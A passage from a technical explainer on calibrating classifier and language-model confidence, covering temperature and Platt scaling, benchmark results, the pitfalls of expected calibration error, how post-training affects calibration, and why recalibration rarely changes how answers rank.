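| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | Did not converge | 4.36 |
| ResNet-50, car models | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
| Word-averaging network, 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Word-averaging network, Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

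Temperature scaling reduced ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was the Reuters network, whose ECE was already below 1%, so there was little to correct.

The single temperature also performed well against methods with far more parameters. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images and left the network worse calibrated than before. Vector scaling fitted 200 parameters, but its multipliers were nearly equal across classes, so the result was almost the same as dividing by one temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that one number could describe most of these networks' miscalibration. They also wrote that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on images, but in their own results, for example, histogram binning did better on the car and house-number datasets, and vector scaling did slightly better on two of the CIFAR-100 networks.

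Calibration error before scaling varied with the network's design and training. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider. It was also higher with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, and with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

### A benchmark of 1,791 experiments

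A few image networks from 2017 are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Berta and colleagues assembled a much larger test, CalArena, with 1,791 experiments that each pair a trained model with a dataset. All but 41 use tabular data. The tabular models range from logistic regression and random forests to recent neural networks pretrained on many tables, and the image models include ResNets and vision transformers.

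For each experiment, they fitted dozens of corrections on the model's validation predictions and applied them to its test predictions. Their main measure is how much a correction reduces the Brier score. A correction that uses only the model's outputs cannot make those outputs more informative, so any true reduction must come from better calibration. If the correction blurs useful distinctions between answers, that raises the Brier score and makes the measured reduction smaller.

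The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score, multiplied by 100. Negative values mean the correction made the score worse. Comparisons are safest within a row, since the Brier score's scale differs between tasks.

| Tests | Experiments | Temperature | Platt on logits | Regularised matrix | Unregularised matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | 0.24 | 0.30 | – | – |
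| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | 0.14 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 | 3.39 | – | – |
| Older tabular models, several classes | 520 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Newer tabular models, several classes | 84 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Images, several classes | 20 | 4.09 | 4.52 | 5.17 | −10.12 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Not run | Not run |

With two classes, Platt scaling on logits was among the three best methods overall, along with two similar methods. Quadratic scaling adds a squared-logit term to Platt's formula, and beta calibration gives $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ separate multipliers. Because of its offset, Platt scaling on logits beat temperature scaling in all three two-class rows. Platt's sigmoid worked much less well on probabilities than on logits, gaining 1.08 rather than 3.39 on the two-class image tests.

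Structured matrix scaling, the regularised version in the table, was the best method overall with several classes. It has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but it penalises the offsets, the diagonal entries and the off-diagonal entries separately, with strengths that depend on the number of classes and calibration examples. So the 2017 finding that richer corrections overfit holds for matrix scaling without penalties, but not for every method with that many parameters.

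Berta and colleagues say that unregularised matrix scaling barely improves on temperature scaling, based on how often each method beats its competitors. But by average change in the Brier score, matrix scaling did worse than temperature scaling in all three groups where they ran it. An average gives more weight to large failures than a count of wins does, and some of matrix scaling's failures on images must have been very large.

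Many tabular models gained almost nothing. Platt scaling's average gain on older two-class models was 0.30, with a 95% interval of ±0.39, so the true gain may be zero. On newer multiclass models, even the best correction improved the Brier score by only 0.0003. One likely reason is that Berta and colleagues chose each multiclass model's settings by log-loss, which already favours well-calibrated probabilities.

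The regularised matrix also has a smaller advantage if you need only the top answer's confidence score. On the multiclass image tests, it reduced top-class ECE by 8.9 percentage points, while a single temperature reduced it by 8.6. The matrix gained more on the Brier score partly because it also corrects the other class probabilities. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average by changing some predictions.

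Some of the rankings reverse on ImageNet. The matrix methods were too slow to run with so many classes. Platt scaling, which needs a separate curve for each class there, did worse than one shared temperature. Ensemble temperature scaling had the best result, 0.42.

CalArena doesn't include language models. Berta and colleagues also used fixed settings for every method, so careful tuning might change some rankings.

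### Why ECE can mislead

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.65, of which 75 are right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.75, of which 65 are right. If one group covers all scores from 0.6 to 0.8, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. If the same answers are split into two groups at 0.7, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each group, so the ECE is 0.10. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *h-calibration* that zero error under one grouping does not guarantee a small error under another.

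With unlimited data, a fixed set of groups can only understate the true error, because gaps cancel within groups. With limited data, chance pushes the estimate up, because taking absolute values turns every chance difference into positive error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.8. Exactly 16 of them will be right only about 22% of the time, and the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by 7 percentage points on average. With 2,000 answers, the average difference falls to 0.7 points.

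Gruber and Buettner show in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that this upward bias shrinks as the test set grows and is larger for better-calibrated models. Correcting a model's calibration therefore lowers its true error but raises the bias, so a small test set makes the improvement look smaller than it is. In their experiments, the estimated improvement changed with test set size for all the common calibration measures they tried, but the square root of the Brier score gave stable estimates.

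The bias also limits how precisely we can compare the 2017 results. With 10,000 test images spread over 15 groups, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of roughly one percentage point. The fall from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between temperature scaling's 1.26% and vector scaling's 1.32% is too small to show that either method is better.

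ECE also tends to favour histogram binning and similar methods, because they match confidence to accuracy group by group, which is almost exactly what ECE measures. But these methods erase differences in confidence between answers in the same group. On the older two-class tabular models, Berta and colleagues found that histogram binning with equally filled groups reduced ECE more than any of the other 18 corrections, but it had the worst effect on the Brier score and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Quadratic scaling improved the Brier score most but ranked 13th on ECE.

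The same binning method did much worse on ImageNet. For each class, it sorts the images into ten equal groups by their probability of belonging to that class. A typical class makes up 0.1% of the images, but its top group contains 10% of all images. Even if every image of the class lands in the top group, only 1% of that group belongs to the class, so the method assigns a probability of about 1% at most. An average image is in the top group for about 100 classes, which then have nearly equal probabilities. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points, but because the model's very low confidence matched its low accuracy, ECE still improved by 2.8 points, almost as much as the 3.2 points from temperature scaling.

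For this reason, Berta and colleagues rank methods by the Brier score and report ECE only as a diagnostic. Huang and colleagues also object that minimising log-loss or the Brier score on a calibration set can overfit and leave an unknown amount of calibration error. They propose another objective that bounds the error, and report better results than earlier methods on standard image benchmarks, but CalArena does not include their method.

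### When no temperature works

Some calibration errors remain at any single temperature, even one chosen with perfect knowledge of the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove this in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* for problems in which some inputs could belong to more than one class. For example, a blurred photograph could equally well show a wolf or a husky.

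The theorem concerns a problem with $k$ roughly equally common classes, many of which overlap with a small number of others. The model must also meet two conditions:

- It fits its training data with high confidence. At every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than $\ln k$, and the remaining logits lie within a fixed distance of one another.
- It stays confident nearby. Around many training examples in the overlapping regions, the logit of the labelled class hardly changes over a small distance.

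Suppose a training photograph is labelled "wolf", but similar photographs are equally likely to show wolves or huskies. The model learns to give "wolf" a probability close to 1 for that photograph, and does the same for new ones like it. The correct output would be 0.5 for each animal and zero for everything else. But the logit for "husky" is about as low as the logits for "teapot" and "lorry", so any temperature that raises the probability of "husky" raises theirs too.

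Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and the model gives "wolf" a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. The temperature that minimises log-loss in this region is about 1.45. It gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5 and splits the other half among the remaining 999 classes, so "husky" gets about 0.0005 when its true probability is 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 999$, or about 3.45. Assigning 0.001 to every class would give a divergence of about 6.21.

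Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for the best possible temperature, the average divergence over all inputs is at least

$$c\,\Bigl(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\ln k$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $1-\alpha$ is the minimum share of an overlapping class that lies in the shared region. The bound rises with the amount of overlap and with the number of classes. They describe the scaled model as asymptotically no better than random, because the error of a uniform guess also grows in proportion to $\ln k$. The constants can still differ, as they do in the example, where the scaled model has little more than half the divergence of a uniform guess.

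The theorem is about the whole list of probabilities, not only the top answer. In the example, "wolf" has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so the ECE is zero even though the rest of the list is useless.

Changing how the model trains can avoid the problem. Chidambaram and Ge study Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. An image that is 70% one photograph and 30% another gets a label with the same proportions. The model must therefore learn to divide its probability between the two classes when an input lies between a wolf and a nearby husky. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence then stays below a constant, regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap. The proof requires further assumptions, such as wide spacing between classes that don't overlap. It also requires a version of Mixup that blends $d+1$ examples at a time, where $d$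 is the number of input dimensions. That is impractical for images, but they conjecture that blending pairs is enough.

Chidambaram and Ge tested ordinary Mixup and, on synthetic data, versions that blend three or five examples. In a synthetic two-class problem with little overlap between the classes, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.04 and Mixup 0.12. With heavy overlap, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.47 and Mixup 0.19. To create overlap in image datasets, they paired up classes and switched a share of the training labels within each pair. With half the labels switched on CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.55 for temperature scaling and 0.18 for Mixup.

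It is less clear how well the theorem describes networks used in practice. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 23.2% to 22.6%, even on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The CIFAR-10 networks of Guo and colleagues started between 3% and 5% and ended below 1%. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the difference to training their own networks until they fitted the training data completely, without the usual safeguards such as weight decay or data augmentation. Their poor results for temperature scaling therefore apply mainly to networks trained this way.

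They offer some evidence for the conditions on the model. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the highest logit averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4, a gap well above the required $\ln 10$, or 2.3. When they randomly changed training images, the gap between the labelled class and the highest-scoring other class barely changed. But a random change doesn't turn a photograph of a wolf into one of a husky, and they call this test only an initial justification.

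The requirement that the remaining logits lie close together is less plausible for real images. For a photo of a wolf, a network may give "husky" a logit of 5 and "teapot" a logit of 0, which makes "husky" about 148 times as probable as "teapot" before scaling. The theorem allows a fixed difference of this size, but its bound is then informative only when the number of classes is much larger than 148.

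## What is recalibrated when a language model writes an answer?

A language model that writes freely does not choose from a fixed list of answers, and its token probabilities are only estimates of how the text will continue. Engineers who want to calibrate a written answer must therefore choose which number to recalibrate, and that choice determines whether they can use temperature scaling or only Platt scaling.

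### Why token probabilities are not probabilities of truth

A language model can state the same fact in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose the model writes these with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, and names another city the rest of the time. It gives the right fact 90% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.50.

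Longer answers also get lower probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which takes the earlier tokens as given:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If the tokens in a four-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.62. If every token in a forty-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.13, though the longer answer may be just as likely to be true.

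A false sentence can also have a high probability because people often write it. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Five candidate scores

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the chosen option letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested how well calibrated this score is in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests if the prompt listed the options before asking for a letter. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

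But a letter's probability is only relative to the other options listed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

Some classification tasks have labels of several tokens, such as "Educational Institution". Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, compute the product of token probabilities for each label $a_k$ and rescale the products to sum to one:

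$$P(\text{class } k) = \frac{P(a_k \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_j P(a_j \mid \text{prompt})}$$

Suppose a model usually starts its answer with "The review is", so the probability that its first word is "Positive" is only 0.02, and "Negative" 0.005. Dividing each by their sum gives class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

For a free-form answer, the simplest score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. In the four-token example the sum is −0.485, which is the logarithm of 0.62. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average of −0.121, or a geometric mean probability of 0.89. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If thirty tokens of a sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the year has 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.95.

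Another approach is to ask the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). It doesn't depend directly on the answer's length. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped on short answers, but less on code and written solutions to maths problems.

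P(True) also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite experiments in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A correction fitted to answers presented one way may therefore be wrong for answers presented the other way.

A model can also write its confidence as a number, such as "80%". This needs no access to probabilities, but the number is generated text. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in steps of ten per cent. They also tried putting examples in the prompt to help the models on unfamiliar tasks, but saw no major gains in early experiments and turned to another method. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence. On trivia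 questions, the proposed methods had a better ECE than the baseline probabilities but a worse Brier score, which Estienne and colleagues attribute to poorer discrimination.

The most direct way to handle different wordings of the same answer is to measure agreement among samples. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to the same question at a sampling temperature of 1 and group those that mean the same thing, using a second language model where simple text matching isn't enough. If 35 answers say Paris, 12 say Lyon and 3 say Marseille, the prediction is Paris and the confidence is 0.70. Chance alone moves this confidence by about 6 percentage points with 50 samples and by about 14 with ten. The confidence also applies only to the most common answer, which may not be the one a user received.

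### From a score to a chance of being right

Neither 0.62 nor 0.89 is the chance that the four-token answer is correct. To estimate that chance, an engineer collects answers from the model, has each one marked right or wrong, and fits Platt's curve, $\sigma(as + b)$, to the marks. Suppose $s$ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and the fit gives $a = 6$ and $b = 1.6$. The four-token answer's estimated chance of being correct is then $\sigma(6 \times -0.121 + 1.6)$, or about 0.71. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 1 gets 0.83, because even the model's most probable answers to these questions are sometimes wrong. An answer with an average log-probability of −0.5 gets 0.20.

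If every answer had four tokens, the summed log-probability would be four times the average, so using the sum with $a = 1.5$ would give the same results. The choice between the two scores matters only when answer lengths vary, and labelled data can show which works better.

Platt scaling can also take the other scores as input, but each needs its own fit. For P(True), a natural input is the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". For agreement, the input can be the share $p$ itself or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When all 50 samples agree, the log-odds are infinite, so the engineer has to smooth the count first, for example to 51 out of 52. Spiess and colleagues (2024), cited by Estienne and colleagues, applied Platt scaling to predict whether code written by a language model is correct.

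Temperature scaling is more restrictive than Platt scaling because it requires a logit for every candidate answer. Option letters, class labels and the True/False question each provide a complete list of candidates. The candidates for a freely written answer can't all be listed, because they include every text the model could have written. Dividing the logits at every token position by $T$ would change the token probabilities, but fitting that $T$ to real text would calibrate the model's next-token predictions, not its confidence that the answer is true.

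An engineer could instead treat the product of 0.62 as a two-class probability and divide its log-odds by $T$. But no temperature can move a probability across 0.5, so the forty-token answer, with a product of 0.13, would stay below 0.5 even if 90% of such answers were right. Platt scaling can move a probability across 0.5 because it also adds an offset $b$.

### How post-training changes calibration

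How much correction a score needs depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text. In further training, called post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models but briefly tested an RLHF version. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They had expected the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the behaviour that earns the most reward. If reinforcement learning acted exactly like dividing the logits by 0.4, it would turn a 0.70/0.30 split between two options into 0.89/0.11, and a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original split. They warned that more intensive training might distort the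 probabilities in ways that no temperature could undo.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar comparison for a commercial model, based on the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, but calibration on the same questions was significantly worse after post-training. OpenAI found that the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration didn't come with a general loss of ability.

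Both of these tests used option letters. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for the meaning of free-form answers. They ran Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning, which gave more than 650 evaluations. They measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

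Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no improvement with more capable base models, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The two results concern different scores, so they don't contradict each other.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to their training objective. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning on a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer would lower the log-loss. If the shift is easy to learn, training should already have found it. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence can reduce its loss. They assume, but do not prove, that real training finds all the easy adjustments.

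The explanation applies only to training that minimises log-loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with log-loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This suggests that the training objective matters more for calibration than whether the model follows instructions, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

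Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model therefore scores best by always guessing, and developers who train for such benchmarks have no reason to preserve calibration.

Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's token-level confidence as the reward, without human labels. The method improved calibration on two sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice tests without lowering accuracy. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) leaves the post-trained model unchanged and uses the base model to correct its confidence. The paper warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

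### When one temperature is not enough

A temperature of 2.5 worked for one RLHF model on three tests, but later experiments were less encouraging. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined prompts that contain a few solved examples of the task. On film reviews, one example raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 61% to 93% but also raised its ECE from 0.08 to 0.16. With eight examples, accuracy was 96% and ECE was back to 0.08.

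They then tried to correct LLaMA-2-7B with temperature scaling and with scaling-binning. Scaling-binning first fits a smooth correction, then sorts the results into ten equal groups and replaces each score with its group's average. The table shows results for fitting a separate correction to each prompt, with ECE averaged over prompts with zero to eight examples.

| Task | No correction | Temperature | Scaling-binning |
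|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Inference between sentences (CB) | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.099 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error slightly on every task, but left much more than it usually does in image classifiers. Scaling-binning did far better on two tasks and slightly worse on RTE. Part of its advantage may come from ECE's bias towards binning methods.

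Results from Estienne and colleagues suggest why a temperature did so little. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on five classification tasks. Before any further training, a single temperature was significantly worse than a correction that also adds an offset for each class. An unadapted model may give one label too much probability regardless of the text, for example because the label's name is a common phrase, and only an offset can correct this bias.

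They measured log-loss divided by the loss of a forecast that ignores the text and always gives the overall class frequencies. A value of 1 is therefore no better than knowing how common each class is. These are the median results for Llama with the largest sets of labelled examples:

| Task (classes) | Labelled examples | Unchanged | One multiplier plus offsets | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned plus temperature |
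|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 512 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| News topics (4) | 512 | 1.49 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 896 | 2.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Newsgroup posts (20) | 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Bank customer queries (77) | 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

On four of the five tasks, the unchanged model's probabilities were worse than the class frequencies alone. Offsets fixed much of this but barely helped on film reviews, where the unchanged model also made many errors and its scores contained little information to recover.

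A single temperature was the best correction after fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model how common each class is, so the only remaining problem was overconfidence from overfitting. On film reviews, the temperature halved the loss without changing any decisions.

Fitting the temperature requires held-out examples, which leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues get around this in four steps:

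1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Fit the temperature to this model's outputs on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

This assumes that the second model is about as overconfident as the first, and the results suggest that it usually is. The results also include an exception to Estienne and colleagues' claim that the combination was the best method in every setting. For Qwen on film reviews with 32 labelled examples, the loss was 0.32 for the unchanged model, 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.53 after adding the temperature. Step 2 had about ten examples, and the model got only about one review in twenty wrong, so many of these small sets probably contained no errors. Fitting on a set without errors pushes the temperature towards zero.

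### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, which changes what the probability of the final answer measures. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 60% of samples and to 48 in the other 40%. Once the reasoning has reached a result, the model repeats it with a probability of perhaps 0.99. Both answers then get a score of 0.99, which reflects only how well each answer matches the reasoning before it. Measuring confidence by agreement among samples would give 42 a score of 0.60.

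Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of high confidence when they prompted LLaMA-30B to explain its answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, adding eight solved examples raised accuracy from 36% to 65% but also raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.29.

Agreement among a model's answers has problems too. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. Their theory predicts this difference. Under the theory, calibration requires a model to be able to predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone, and on a hard problem that spread becomes clear only after the model has reasoned. To check this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen 2.5 base models to predict each model's final answers directly from school maths questions. Where the add-on predicted the answers more accurately,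 the model was also better calibrated.

The base models were underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. Platt scaling can correct this by raising all the scores. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on school problems but overconfident on competition-level ones, so a curve fitted to the school problems would worsen their overconfidence on the competition problems.

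These results come from open models that were prompted to reason. Training a model for long reasoning could improve or worsen its calibration. Training with the reward based on token-level confidence, for example, improved it.

### What an interface has to return

Engineers who run a model on their own hardware can read all its logits. Those who use a commercial model can read only what the provider's interface returns. Some interfaces return the log-probability of each written token and of a few alternatives, while others return only text. Access can also differ between models from the same provider.

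| Interface returns | Scores it allows | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, agreement among samples | Platt scaling |
| Log-probabilities of the written tokens | Also their sum or average | Platt scaling |
| Log-probabilities of the top alternatives as well | Also option letters and P(True), if the list includes them | Platt scaling, or a temperature over the listed options |
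| All logits | All of the above | Either method |

A short list of token probabilities is enough to rescale four option letters, but not the whole vocabulary. If the interface lists two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, the missing 0.02 could belong to one other token or be spread over 100,000. At $T = 2$, the top token's probability would be 0.69 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, and the user can't tell from the list which case applies.

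An engineer who sees only the model's text can still estimate P(True) by asking the True/False question many times and counting the replies, provided the interface samples at a temperature of 1. This estimate is too coarse for very confident answers. For example, 20 replies would all be "True" more than half the time whether P(True) was 0.97 or 0.99.

An open model that returns its logits can also judge the commercial model's answers. But Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, so a small judge may have trouble spotting a stronger model's mistakes.

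For short answers that simple matching can group, an engineer can measure agreement among samples without a second judge. But with 50 samples per question, the model must generate 50,000 answers to 1,000 labelled questions before the engineer can fit the two parameters of Platt scaling, and another 50 answers for each new question after deployment.

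## Does recalibration help separate wrong answers from right ones?

Platt scaling of a single confidence score doesn't help separate wrong answers from right ones, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Temperature scaling can change the order when a model chooses among three or more classes, but the effect in experiments is small.

### Why the order stays the same

Let $s$ be a confidence score and $f$ a strictly increasing function used to correct it. For any two answers $i$ and $j$, if $s_i > s_j$, then $f(s_i) > f(s_j)$, and if the two scores are equal, the corrected scores are equal too. The correction therefore keeps the answers in the same order. AUROC uses the scores only to rank answers, so it can't change. At 60% coverage, the system accepts the 60% of answers with the highest scores, and these are the same answers as before. This holds at every coverage,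 so the risk-coverage curve and the area under it (AURC) also stay the same.

Platt's curve $\sigma(as+b)$ is strictly increasing whenever $a$ is positive, so it ranks answers in the same order as the original score $s$. To change the order, an engineer has to use a different score, such as agreement among samples.

Two-class temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of examples by confidence, because the top probability, $\sigma(|z_1 - z_2|/T)$, rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature.

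Recalibration changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. In the invented test with 200 answers, a threshold of 0.7 accepted the middle and high groups, and about 26% of the accepted answers were wrong. If a correction replaces each group's confidence with its accuracy (0.55, 0.65 or 0.80), the same threshold accepts only the high group, and the error rate falls to 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 on the original scores accepts exactly the same answers, so the lower error rate doesn't show that recalibration detects errors better.

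The proof requires a strictly increasing function of the score that ranks the answers, and some common corrections don't meet this condition:

- A negative slope reverses the order, so an AUROC of 0.55 becomes 0.45. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is small and the score is only weakly related to correctness.
- An offset can reorder the predictions of a two-class model. Platt scaling keeps inputs in order of their probability of being positive, but the confidence in the predicted class is $\sigma(|az+b|)$. With $a = b = 1$, a positive prediction with a logit of 2 goes from 0.88 to 0.95, while a negative prediction with a logit of −2.5 goes from 0.92 to 0.82.
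- Binning creates ties. Suppose one group contains 50 answers that are 96% right and 50 lower-scored answers that are 84% right. Binning gives all 100 a score of 0.90. A system that accepts only half of them must now choose at random, and its expected error rate rises from 4% to 10%.
- Rounding can also create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer stores both $\sigma(20)$ and $\sigma(25)$ as exactly 1. Ranking by the logits avoids this.

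Isotonic regression also creates ties, but these can help or hurt. In the earlier example with five answers, it merged a correct answer with a wrong one that had scored higher. Because a tie counts as half a win, AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92. This gain is measured on the same labels used to fit the steps, so it may not hold for new answers.

### Temperature scaling with three or more classes

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes for one input, which is the property that Mattei and Loureiro use to single it out among linear corrections. Selective prediction depends on a different order, that of the top probabilities across inputs. If $g_j$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival class $j$, the top probability at temperature $T$ is

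$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

With one rival, a larger gap always means a higher score. With several rivals, the result depends on all the gaps. Consider two inputs to a ten-class model:

| Input | Gaps to the nine rivals | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of 1, eight of 20 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | Nine of 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

At $T = 1$, each of B's nine rivals has little probability, but doubling the temperature raises each of their terms, $e^{-3.3/T}$, from 0.037 to 0.19. A has only one rival that matters, and its term rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The two inputs swap places when $e^{-1/T} = 9e^{-3.3/T}$, which gives $T = 2.3/\ln 9$, or about 1.05, and A ranks first at every higher temperature.

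Temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. As $T$ approaches zero, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so inputs rank by the distance between their top two logits. This puts B first, with a distance of 3.3 against A's 1. As $T$ grows large, $e^{-g_j/T}$ approaches $1 - g_j/T$, so inputs rank by the sum of their gaps, and A comes first because its gaps total 161 and B's total 29.7. A fitted temperature moves the ranking towards one of these criteria or the other.

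Whether the change helps depends on which kind of input the model more often gets right. Fitting $T$ by log-loss optimizes the accuracy of the probabilities, so any improvement in the ranking is a side effect.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar example of a swap with three classes, but argues that temperature can reorder only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs, since two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This argument is too strong, because a pair that swaps at one of those temperatures stays swapped until the curves cross again, if they ever do. The number of swaps in a real model, and whether they help, has to be measured.

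### The gap to a perfect ordering

For such measurements, Rabanser and Papernot compare a real selective classifier with one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all questions, the perfect ordering accepts only right answers until coverage reaches $a$. Beyond that point it has to add wrong ones. Its accuracy at coverage $c$ is therefore

$$\text{acc}^*(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

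The selective-classification gap is the difference between this and the accuracy the system actually achieves:

$$\Delta(c) = \text{acc}^*(c) - \text{acc}(c)$$

The invented three-group model is right 70.5% of the time. At 50% coverage, 80% of its accepted answers are right, but a perfect ordering would reach 100%, so the gap is 0.20. At 80% coverage, 74% are right and the best possible is 88%, so the gap is 0.14. At full coverage the gap is always zero, because every ordering accepts every answer. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC, which is how far the AURC exceeds the lowest value possible at that accuracy.

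Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper bound on the gap measured on a test set:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

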